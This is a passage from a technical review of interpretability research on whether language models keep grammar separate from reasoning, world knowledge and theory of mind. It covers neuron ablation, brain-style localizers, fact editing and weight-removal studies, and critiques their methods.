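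People with severe aphasia lose far more grammatical ability than the ablated models did. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two patients, S.A. and G.S., who scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. S.A. still worked out 19 of 25 rules for turning one list of numbers into another, and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as healthy volunteers. They also solved 25 and 26 of 30 puzzles about patterns of shapes, well above the average for their age. Ablation that lowers a model's grammar score by 6 to 9 points is not a comparable test of whether reasoning survives a severe loss of grammar.

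In one example of a more severe lesion, Han and colleagues set the top 5% of neurons for a domain to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, 50 times as many as in the main experiment. They then asked the model about two identical rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The intact model explained correctly, in good English, that the heated band would pull back less strongly and not return fully to its original length. Without its language neurons, the model reached the same conclusions but made errors of syntax and word formation, while removing its physical reasoning neurons led it to write grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions.

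This looks much more like aphasia, but it is one answer to one question. It also comes from a setting in which the domains are less separate. When Han and colleagues replaced the values of the top 5% of neurons in the same model with those from the corrupted input, tasks in other domains lost 16.6 points on average. The same experiment would be much more convincing with free-form answers to hundreds of questions, scored separately for grammar and reasoning.

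### How many neurons to count

The separation between domains depends on how many neurons the researchers select for each task. The overlaps in the next table are averages over all six models, and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B, with the four domains counted equally.

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Loss within domains | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
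| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains stayed highly significant throughout, but the ratio of overlaps fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance. Chance overlap probably explains little of the decline, because two random sets, each containing 5% of the neurons, would overlap by only about 2.6%, far below the 10.2% observed between domains.

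Their other explanation is more plausible. The neurons that matter most to a task tend to be specific to its domain, while those that matter less are often useful for many kinds of task. If so, whether the model has modules depends partly on how many of the supporting neurons one counts as part of a module. A module clearly includes more than the top 0.1% of neurons, since interfering with the top 1% does considerably more damage within the domain.

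The selection also uses only the last token before the answer, but the model does much of its processing of the prompt at earlier tokens. If grammar and reasoning share neurons for that processing, this method would probably miss them.

### Whether similar prompts explain the result

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words, such as numbers in arithmetic prompts and references to people in social prompts. The neurons might therefore group by topic rather than by the kind of thinking a task requires.

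Han and colleagues tested this with four measures of prompt similarity. TF-IDF compares the prompts' words, giving more weight to rare ones. GloVe averages numerical representations of the words' meanings. SBERT uses a small neural network trained to judge whether whole sentences have similar meanings. The fourth measure uses the representations of the tokens as they enter Qwen2.5-32B, before the model has processed them. The researchers then grouped the tasks by each measure, as they had done with the neurons.

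| Basis for grouping the tasks | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Shared words (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's input representations | 0.04 |

None of the measures of prompt similarity came close to neuron overlap. Han and colleagues also ran a regression on all 1,035 pairs of tasks to test whether sharing a domain still predicted overlap after controlling for prompt similarity. It did with every measure, but the coefficient for sharing a domain was only 0.14 when they controlled for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. The meaning of the prompts therefore seems to account for a good part of the overlap, but not all of it.

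All four measures compare the prompts and ignore the answers, even though the neurons come from the last token, where the model is about to produce its answer. Most of the arithmetic tasks and several of the coding tasks have numbers as answers, so they might share neurons that only raise the scores of numbers. This can't fully explain the overlap among arithmetic tasks, because Kisako and colleagues found that sums in digits and sums in words rely on largely interchangeable circuits, although one kind ends in "5" and the other in "five". Comparing the answers as well would still have been useful.

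A further check used GPT-2 small, which fails most of the tasks. If the data or the method alone produced the domains, they should have appeared in GPT-2 as well. The model got 77% of the language pairs right, but only 3% of the pairs in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. The reasoning scores are below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions of a question.

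The separation between domains was weaker in GPT-2, where overlap was 2.67 times as high within domains as across them. When Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, the ratio dropped to 1.57 and was barely significant (p = 0.05). Leaving out any other domain did not weaken the effect. So GPT-2 showed clear organization only for language, the one domain it could handle. Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to do the tasks.

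That conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison is not very informative. If a model gives the same answer to both versions of a question, its scores are weak evidence of how any model answers correctly, and the selected neurons may be mostly noise. Low overlap would then be expected whether or not similar prompts drive the result in capable models. Han and colleagues also describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but their measured effect size was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the large models, so the effect was about half as strong as in the weakest of them.

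### How different the tasks within a domain are

A domain is interesting as a module only if its tasks differ from each other. Five of the eight language tasks involve grammatical number. Three of them require a noun to agree with "this" or "these" and differ only in whether the noun is regular, irregular or preceded by an adjective. The other two are subject–verb agreement and the wug test. The remaining three language tasks involve pronoun gender, negative polarity and hypernymy.

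If a model reused a few neurons for singular and plural, these five tasks would overlap strongly even without any general system for language. They make up 10 of the 28 pairs of language tasks. If the other 18 pairs overlapped by only 1%, the same as tasks in different domains, the ten number pairs would need an average overlap of about 26% to produce the 9.9% that Han and colleagues report for language as a whole. That is high but not implausible for tasks this similar. The average for language is therefore compatible with either a broad formal system or a shared signal for number. The overlap between two tasks outside this group, such as negative polarity and hypernymy, would distinguish these explanations much better than the average does.

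Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, which presents two solved examples and then a third case to label. In one task, the examples show wet peat moss absorbing light and a window pane reflecting it, and the model must label a piece of charcoal. Han and colleagues included the examples because accuracy was too low without them. A model might solve all seven tasks by finding the more similar example and copying its label, and the tasks would then share neurons for matching and copying. Three of the social tasks also give two solved examples, which might contribute to the relatively high overlap between physical reasoning and the other domains.

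The corrupted inputs cause a different problem in some of the reasoning tasks. One logic task states that proud farmers are smart, that smart farmers are bold, and that farmers are proud, then asks which of two conclusions is right. The corrupted input asks which is *wrong*. Both versions require the same deduction, so comparing them largely cancels it out and leaves the model's handling of "right" and "wrong". Three of the four logic tasks work this way. The two physical tasks without the shared template are similar. One asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its corrupted version asks which is harder. Neurons that work out the physical facts could be essential to these tasks and still receive low scores.

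The arithmetic tasks don't have this problem, because changing a number changes the calculation. They also cover different operations and use both digits and words. Together with the large losses from ablation, this makes formal reasoning the best-supported of the three reasoning domains, at least for arithmetic.

### How closely the domains match the brain

Han and colleagues say the models' organization mirrors that of the human brain. They acknowledge that researchers have never tested many of the 46 tasks in a brain scanner, and that they assigned those tasks to a brain network based on the network's general function.

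Han and colleagues assigned logic to the multiple demand network, but this may be wrong. Kean and colleagues, in a paper that shares Fedorenko as a co-author, scanned people judging syllogisms and compared easy deductions with harder ones. One harder deduction starts from "If the block is large, then it is not yellow" and the fact that the block is yellow, and concludes that the block is not large. The language network responded to both easy and harder deductions about as strongly as to ordinary sentences, which is expected because people had to read them. Neither the language network nor the multiple demand network responded more to the harder deductions, but other frontal and parietal areas did.

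*A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* identifies a network of frontal areas, distinct from the multiple demand network, that responds to deduction, multiplication and division. Eight of the 20 formal tasks in the model study involve logic, multiplication or division. If models were organized like the brain at this level of detail, those tasks might separate from addition and code. The clustering can't show whether they do, because Han and colleagues fixed the number of groups at four in advance.

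Another reason physical reasoning is a loose match is that the boundary between it and general mental effort is blurred even in the brain. In an earlier brain study, *Intuitive physical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues showed 40 people videos of unstable block towers and asked them either where more of the blocks would fall or whether the tower had more yellow or more blue blocks. The areas that responded more to the first question did not overlap with the language system. They did overlap with the multiple demand system, although the two had different fine-grained patterns of activity. *Distinct and shared neural resources* also reports that regions that follow the movement of physical objects respond more when people have to remember more locations in a grid.

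Predicting how a tower will fall is also quite different from choosing "sinks" for an iron chain, which may require little more than knowing what iron is like. Han and colleagues have no separate domain for recalling facts, so they can't tell whether their physical tasks would separate from questions about capitals or animals. This omission also matters for the wider hypothesis, because world knowledge is a central part of functional competence. In the study by Hanna and colleagues, the two capital-city tasks formed their own group.

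No one appears to have published a direct replication or a reply. The closest independent support comes from Kisako and colleagues, who studied edges instead of neurons and found arithmetic and grammar largely separate in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two research groups using different methods therefore support the boundary between grammar and arithmetic, but the evidence for boundaries around physical and social reasoning comes only from Han and colleagues. An earlier study, *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models* (2025), found less modularity and recommended that fine-tuning use distributed learning "rather than rigid modular interventions".

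## Finding language units with contrasts borrowed from brain imaging

Han and colleagues chose neurons by their effect on a model's answers, but other researchers choose units the way neuroscientists choose brain regions, by comparing responses to two sets of stimuli. In ten models, zeroing the 1% of units that respond most selectively to sentences brought grammar scores close to chance. But a model damaged this way can't understand questions either, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is separate from language. The same approach has been much less successful at finding units for reasoning or theory of mind.

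### Running the localizer on a model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, took their stimuli from the human localizer: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. Models split invented words into several tokens, so the researchers cut every text to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. They then followed these steps:

1. Run the model on all the texts and record every unit's activation at the last token.
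2. Calculate how reliably each unit responds more strongly to sentences than to non-words.
3. Select the most selective units, up to 1% of the total.
4. Set those units to zero and test the model.

A unit here is one number in the residual stream at the end of a layer. Llama-3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers each, or 131,072 units, so the top 1% contains 1,310. Because the residual stream is a running total, zeroing one of these units removes contributions from many components, whereas zeroing an MLP neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

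The measure of selectivity in step 2 is Welch's t statistic:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences/240 + variance for non-words/240)

Suppose a unit's activation averages 1.2 for sentences and 0.8 for non-words, with a variance of 0.25 in both cases. Then t = 0.4/0.046, or about 8.8. A unit with the same difference in averages but more variable responses would have a lower t.

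### How much language the models lose

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. BLiMP and SyntaxGym test grammar. GLUE is broader and includes tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The next table shows average accuracy across the ten models.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Top 0.125% of language units zeroed | Random 0.125% zeroed | Top 1% of language units zeroed | Random 1% zeroed |
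|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyntaxGym | 80.8% | 62.8% | 80.4% | 34.4% | 78.0% |
| BLiMP | 82.7% | 71.7% | 82.5% | 58.7% | 80.8% |
| GLUE | 56.5% | 48.5% | 56.2% | 41.3% | 54.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on BLiMP, so the models lost most of the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures. Han and colleagues caused a much smaller loss, 6 to 9 points, when they set language neurons to zero or to their average values. The damage also affected free text. After "The quick brown fox", a damaged Mistral-7B wrote "fool" repeatedly, but it continued the sentence normally after losing the same number of random units.

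Some models were much more fragile than others. Zeroing 46 units in Gemma-2B lowered its BLiMP score from 81% to 56%, while zeroing 163 units in Llama-3.1 8B lowered that model's score only from 82% to 80%.

The selected units also behave somewhat like the brain's language areas. They respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with grammatical structure, and least to scrambled non-words. They respond less to equations and computer code than to natural language. Random units don't show this pattern.

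But the model has no equivalent of the men with aphasia who could still do subtraction. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. Their experiment shows that language depends on these units, but not that the model can reason without them. Han and colleagues found much less damage to reasoning when they removed language neurons, perhaps because they removed individual MLP neurons instead of parts of the residual stream that every later layer reads.

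### How well the units predict brain activity

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the language units predict activity in the human language network. They gave a model the same sentences that people had read in a scanner, then trained a linear regression to predict the brain responses from the model's activations. They scored the regression by the correlation between predicted and actual responses to sentences left out of training.

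In one of the two datasets, 5 people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences. In the other, 15 people read short passages on a range of topics.

When only 0.03% of a model's units were used (40 in Llama-3.1 8B), the language units predicted brain activity significantly better than random units in both datasets. The difference was no longer significant at 0.125% in the passage dataset or at 0.5% in the sentence dataset.

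At 1%, the size that did the most damage to grammar, language units predicted the brain no better than random units did. A regression can combine weak signals from many units, and a thousand random units probably carry enough information to predict the brain equally well. The brain data therefore support the claim that the most selective units are especially informative, but they don't show that the whole 1% is the model's language network.

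### Whether the damage comes from outlier units

Hanna and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which is that the localizer may select units whose activations are far larger than the rest. Setting such units to zero can harm everything the model does, so a loss of grammar would be weak evidence for a specialized language system.

Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 100 leaves its t statistic unchanged, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor as the difference between the means. A unit with unusually large activations is therefore selected only if it responds differently to sentences and non-words. That could easily happen, because a string of invented words is unusual input for a model in many ways besides lacking grammar.

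The comparison with random units doesn't resolve the objection, because a random 1% of the model's units would usually miss most of the outliers if there are only a handful. Gemma-2B provides weak evidence that such units matter. Zeroing random units lowered its SyntaxGym score from 80% to 66%, while no other model lost much more than 3 points. The 66% is an average over three random draws, one of which may have included a unit the model needs.

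A good test would replace each language unit's activation with its average value, which keeps outliers large, and compare the effect with that of doing the same to random units of similar magnitude. It would also need to measure reasoning with questions the damaged model can still parse. No one appears to have published such a test for the contrast between sentences and non-words, and AlKhamissi and colleagues do not appear to have replied to the objection.

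Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They used the same kind of localizer to study grammar in finer detail, comparing grammatical sentences with nearly identical ungrammatical ones, as in "the keys are" and "the keys is", instead of sentences with non-words. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP.

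To control for outliers, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labeled half of them "ungrammatical". If the method always selected the same outliers, two separate halves of these data should have produced similar sets of units. The sets shared only 1.03% of their units, about what is expected by chance. With the real labels, the two halves shared between 63% and 95%, depending on the phenomenon.

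This control is weaker than it looks because the overlap would be close to 1% whether or not outliers respond to real grammatical errors. Random labels create no real difference for any unit to respond to, so even an outlier would rarely get a high t score.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also repeated their ablations by setting units to their average values instead of zero, and the selected units still mattered more than random ones. An outlier set to its average stays large, so this test is better evidence and makes the objection less likely to explain their results on grammar. The objection could still explain the results of AlKhamissi and colleagues, whose contrast selects different units and whose ablations did far more damage.

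### Whether different kinds of grammar share units

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the top 1% of units for a phenomenon, accuracy on new examples of it fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma-3 4B and 12.7 in Mistral-7B to only 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. So in some models, the selected units respond reliably to an error but aren't very important for detecting it.

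The researchers then compared the units for every pair of phenomena and reported the share of one set that also belongs to the other. All sets within a model are the same size, so a 23% share corresponds to an IoU of 0.13.

| Type of grammar | Overlap within the type | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with grammar other than agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these keys") | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
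| Subject and verb ("the keys are") | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("the girl saw herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Overlap within types is high partly because some tasks are nearly the same. The two most similar phenomena share 86% of their units. Both test whether a determiner and a noun match in number, and they differ only in which of the two words changes. Overlap between types is more informative. Subject-verb agreement shares 23% of its units with other kinds of agreement, but only 7% with the rest of grammar.

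Some of the shared units may respond to a change of word, whether or not it breaks a grammatical rule. In another control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. The units that responded to these substitutions overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%. The researchers point out that this is less than the overlap between kinds of agreement, but it is more than the overlap between agreement and other grammar.

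Except for agreement, linguists' categories often didn't predict which phenomena would share units. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for example, shared 2.1% of their units with each other and 3.0% with other phenomena. No unit in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, though one unit in Gemma was for 52. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that models don't have general-purpose units for syntax.

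*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results, using activation patching instead of a localizer. It reports one shared mechanism for filler-gap dependencies, as in "What did she buy?", where "what" is the object of the later verb "buy", but no unified mechanism for negative polarity items such as "ever".

These results make it less likely that models have a single system for formal competence. They also make it more plausible that much of the overlap Han and colleagues found among language tasks came from units for agreement rather than from a general language system.

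The evidence from other languages is also mixed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the analysis in Gemma with Russian and Chinese. In Russian, the different kinds of agreement shared 22% to 26% of their units with each other and 16% to 19% with other kinds of grammar. In Chinese, they shared at most 2.5% with each other, so the evidence for a common set of agreement units is very weak.

Units for agreement overlapped by 10% between Russian and English and by 2.2% between Chinese and English. In a wider comparison of subject–verb agreement across 57 languages, pairs of languages with more similar syntax tended to share more units, with a rank correlation of 0.46. Grammar units in a multilingual model therefore seem to be partly shared across languages and partly specific to each, which further complicates the idea of one formal system.

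### Units for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted the localizers for two of the brain's other networks. For the multiple demand network, they compared hard sums such as "151 + 192" with easy ones such as "7 + 15". For the theory of mind network, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about something like an outdated photograph or record. Both sets of stories involve false information, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind.

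They zeroed the top 1% of units from each localizer in ten instruction-tuned models. On multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark, average accuracy fell from 37.5% to 34.3%, compared with 35.7% after removing random units. Several models started only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, which left little room for accuracy to fall. In the two best models at mathematics, both versions of Qwen2.5, removing random units lowered accuracy about as much as removing the selected ones.

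AlKhamissi and colleagues saw signs of specialization in three models, where they expected removing the units to lower scores more on harder questions. This pattern isn't clear in their detailed scores. In Phi-3.5-Mini, one of the three, scores fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than 5 on the hardest.

The results for theory of mind were just as uneven. In Mistral-7B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on false-belief questions from 79% to 64%, while removing random units lowered it to 70%. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing the selected units lowered accuracy from 82% to 77%, but removing random units lowered it to 47%.

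*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two localizers more thoroughly, on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. It compared the selected units with 15 random sets and with the units that had the lowest activation.

Removing the selected units did not cause a significantly larger loss than removing the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, removing the least active units did significantly more damage than removing the selected or random ones. This is surprising, because setting a unit to zero should change little if it was already close to zero. One possible explanation is that the "lowest" activations include large negative values.

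On all three theory of mind benchmarks, ablating the units found by the arithmetic localizer also hurt performance more than ablating those found by the theory of mind localizer. Jamaa and colleagues conclude that the method may not distinguish the two abilities. They did not test the language localizer, so their results don't directly undermine the evidence for grammar deficits. Still, the results show that a contrast that works in the brain can fail to find units with the expected role in a model.

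The small number of stimuli may be part of the problem. Selecting the top 1% of units always produces a set, even if no unit responds to beliefs. With only ten stories in each condition and more than 100,000 units, many units will score highly by chance.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, therefore built a much larger stimulus set, with 100 new examples per condition. The stories cover false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games and moral responsibility. With this set, they report causal evidence for theory of mind units that the smaller set had not clearly revealed.

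The main question was whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, which involves both formal and functional competence. If a model uses its theory of mind units to understand "it is cold in here" as a request, that kind of language use is part of functional competence.

They first compared the accuracy of 48 models on 22 theory of mind datasets and 16 pragmatics datasets. Models that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68. A model's theory of mind score also predicted its pragmatics score better than its general language score did, even after the researchers accounted for the model's size and whether it had been fine-tuned.

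The second result is less impressive than it sounds. The measure of general language ability included BLiMP, on which capable models barely differ. The ten models in the language localizer study all scored between 80% and 86%, and scores that vary so little can't predict much. Models that reason better in general would also tend to do well on both theory of mind and pragmatics, whether or not the two share a mechanism.

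Tsvilodub and colleagues call their combined evidence from test scores and ablation "suggestive" of shared mechanisms, which seems about right. If the finding holds up, understanding a hint would depend on some of the same mechanisms as reasoning about beliefs.

### When the two kinds of competence appear in training

Researchers can also look for a separation by following a model as it learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training text. They used copies that Pythia's developers had saved throughout training and released.

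They measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, and functional competence with six benchmarks on world knowledge, social and physical reasoning, and common sense. At each point they also used the localizer to select 128 language units and measured *brain alignment*, which is how well the activity of those units predicted recordings from the human language network. They used five sets of recordings and divided the scores by how well other people's brain activity predicted the same responses.

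Brain alignment hardly changed during the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply and leveled off at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. Formal competence leveled off at about 4 billion tokens. Functional competence developed later and kept improving after brain alignment and formal competence had leveled off. The three smallest models did so poorly on the functional tests that the researchers left them out of this comparison.

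Across training, formal competence predicted brain alignment significantly better than functional competence did. AlKhamissi and colleagues take this as evidence that the human language network mainly handles formal aspects of language.

The result fits that view, but brain alignment and grammar scores both rise early and then flatten, so anything else that a model learns early would also track alignment well. The brain recordings also cover only the language network. Functional competence might track activity in the multiple demand or theory of mind networks, a possibility that AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest testing next.

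Untrained models, whose weights are random, complicate the comparison further. They reached about half the brain alignment of trained models, mostly because they combine information from several words. They scored at chance on the functional tests but above chance on the grammar tests. Since they couldn't know any English, the grammar tests probably contain some cues unrelated to grammar.

The different timing shows that a model can learn most of the grammar in these benchmarks well before it learns much about the world. But the timing doesn't show that the two abilities use different units, since a model could later reason with the same units it first used for grammar.

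## What editing and removing weights shows about facts and grammar

Researchers can also change a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and test which abilities remain. World knowledge is part of functional competence, so if its circuits are separate from those for formal competence, researchers should be able to remove facts without harming grammar.

Circuit studies change activations on one prompt at a time. An edit to the weights affects every later prompt, so researchers can test the same damaged model on capital cities, sums and verb agreement. Editing weights resembles a brain injury more closely, but it is cruder. Hanna and colleagues know of no weight-editing equivalent of activation patching. Most weight studies instead set weights to zero, which has the same drawback as zero ablation.

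### Neurons for facts and neurons for grammar

Two studies popularized the idea that facts are stored in particular places in a model. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) used integrated gradients to find the MLP neurons that most raise the probability of a correct answer, such as "Ottawa" for the capital of Canada. It traced each fact to two to five neurons, mostly in the top layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) placed recall in the middle layers, where an MLP block retrieves the fact before attention copies it into the answer. Its editing method, ROME, rewrites one fact at a time by changing MLP weights.

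Both studies concentrated on facts, which left open whether the same methods would also find neurons for grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, found that they do. They tested BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, on phrases such as "those horses", where "that" would be wrong. The knowledge-neuron method selected the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and a second neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of the nouns paired with "that".

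Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words, such as "both" and "several", less likely. It had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with plurals but can also describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting"). The neuron therefore seems to reflect both the grammatical rule and which words usually occur together.

The neurons for agreement were about as concentrated as those for facts, and both kinds were in the top layers. Neither kind had much effect on the model's choices. Suppressing the agreement neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the grammatical choices. In earlier tests that Niu and colleagues cite, editing knowledge neurons changed between 1.66% and 47.86% of facts, depending on the model and dataset.

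The editing method ROME changed 96% to 100% of the targeted facts, but the changes were narrow. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Edits to grammar were narrow too. When an edit made the model write "is" after "the authors near the taxi drivers", the model still used plural verbs after "the pilots near the taxi drivers".

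Niu and colleagues suggest that facts and grammar may depend on the same mechanism. Their evidence doesn't quite establish that, because two abilities can use different neurons in the same layers. But it removes one reason to believe in a separate store of facts. If a few influential neurons in the top layers count as a store, then grammatical agreement also has one in the same layers.

### Removing chosen facts

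Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for individual weights whose removal would erase chosen facts and nothing else. They used a mask that selects which weights to remove from the upper half of GPT-2's layers. They trained the mask to make the model's predictions for the chosen facts uninformative, leave its predictions for other facts and ordinary text unchanged, and remove as few weights as possible.

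They measured the damage with *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A model with a perplexity of 20 predicts about as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely words. The table shows how much perplexity changed in GPT-2 small.

| What they removed | Target facts (162.4 before) | Other facts (73.2 before) | Ordinary text (37.7 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected weights (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
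| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Selected neurons (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

Removing the selected weights suppressed the target facts and left almost everything else intact. Removing whole neurons was less precise, and it damaged other facts more than removing random neurons did.

The target facts in this table state which category something belongs to, as in "A house is a building". Hanna and colleagues class this relation, called hypernymy, as formal competence, so the result is weak evidence on whether models separate world knowledge from language. Bayazit and colleagues also tested facts from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense knowledge. Perplexity rose by 636.4 on the target facts, 2.8 on other facts and 0.2 on ordinary text.

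A mask trained without protecting other facts suppressed those as well. Their perplexity rose by about 1,700, while that of ordinary text rose by 0.2. Facts in general may therefore depend on weights that matter little for predicting ordinary text. But all the facts appeared in short, formulaic sentences, so the mask may have removed the model's ability to complete such sentences rather than its knowledge.

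A search that penalizes damage to everything else can show that a fact can be removed, but not that the model keeps it in one place. Masks trained from different random starting points to remove the same facts overlapped by only 3% to 4% (measured by IoU). Removing the weights in three such masks together raised perplexity on the target facts by 1,984, compared with 379 for a single mask, so the facts must depend on many more weights than any one mask contains. It would also help to know whether a mask could remove one rule of grammar just as cleanly, because clean removal would then not distinguish facts from grammar.

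In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), Elhelo, Globerson and Geva extended the method to models with up to 27 billion parameters. They trained a separate mask over attention heads and MLP neurons for each combination of fact and question format, such as open-ended or multiple-choice. In one test of OLMo-2 7B on countries' official languages, removing the selected units lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29% to 89% of its original value. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%.

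How models learn facts suggests the same thing. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3 7B through training and looked at facts it could already recall in one format. In 47.9% of testable cases, it did not yet recall the fact in another format that it could generally handle.

The masks might block different routes to the same stored fact, or they might remove separate copies of it. Either way, recall depends partly on the form of the question. Blocking recall in one format doesn't erase the fact from the model. In Gemma-2 9B, the masks for facts about landmarks lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it could reason in writing first.

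### Removing language

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, tried the opposite and removed the weights that matter most for language. They estimated the importance of each weight θ in two LLaMA-2 models as

importance ≈ |g × θ|

where g is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that weight. The product approximates how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They added up the scores while training the models further on text in six languages.

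Zeroing the most important 3% of weights in the 7B model raised perplexity on Spanish text from 17 to about 52,000. Zeroing a random 3% raised it only to 19, and zeroing the least important 3% had almost no effect. The results were similar in the other languages tested.

Zhang and colleagues call these weights a core region for linguistic competence, but they measured the effect of removing them only with perplexity. They did not test whether the model kept its knowledge or reasoning, and a model that can't predict ordinary text can hardly answer questions. The region may contain weights that the model needs for everything. In the 13B model, resetting a single parameter raised perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000, but that doesn't show that the parameter contains the model's grammar.

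Outliers like this one don't explain the whole effect. When Zhang and colleagues kept the two most extreme dimensions, removing the next most important one raised perplexity only to 11, but removing ten still raised it to about 514,000. This suggests that the region contains many important weights, but not that they are specific to language.

*Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, noted that better language ability does not always come with more knowledge. It said this "might imply" separate regions for knowledge, a question the 2024 paper left to future work.

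Zhang and colleagues tested knowledge after removing weights specific to one language. Without its Arabic weights, the 7B model's accuracy on MMLU, an English exam covering many subjects, fell only from 42.5% to 39.3%, so it seems to have kept its knowledge in English. On an Arabic exam, its accuracy fell from 25.6% to 1.5%, probably more because the damaged model tended strongly to answer "A" than because it had lost knowledge. The researchers had excluded every question whose right answer was "A".

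### Separating recall from reasoning

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, because they did not train their edit to remove some abilities and protect others. They ranked parts of the weights by *curvature*, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when the weights shift in a particular direction.

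A direction that matters for many different texts has high curvature on average. A direction that the model uses to recite one passage may have high curvature for that passage, but it has almost none for other texts, so its average is low. Removing the low-curvature directions should therefore remove memorized passages and spare general abilities. For each weight matrix W, the procedure is as follows:

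1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens and record the inputs *a* to the matrix and the gradients *g* at its output.
2. Average *aa*ᵀ over the text to get a matrix A, and *gg*ᵀ to get a matrix G.
3. Find the eigenvectors of both matrices, which are the main directions in which the inputs and gradients vary. Call those of G uᵢ, with strengths λᵢ, and those of A vⱼ, with strengths μⱼ.
4. Rewrite W as a sum of pieces, (uᵢᵀWvⱼ)uᵢvⱼᵀ, each with an estimated curvature of λᵢμⱼ.
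5. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

Merullo and colleagues edited the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, using memorized passages to choose the layers and the 60% threshold. The next table shows some of the results.

| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training text | 99.9% | 3.4% |
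| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| Trivia questions with a relevant article | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| Logical deduction about three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Choosing the right order of adjectives | 77.2% | 72.8% |

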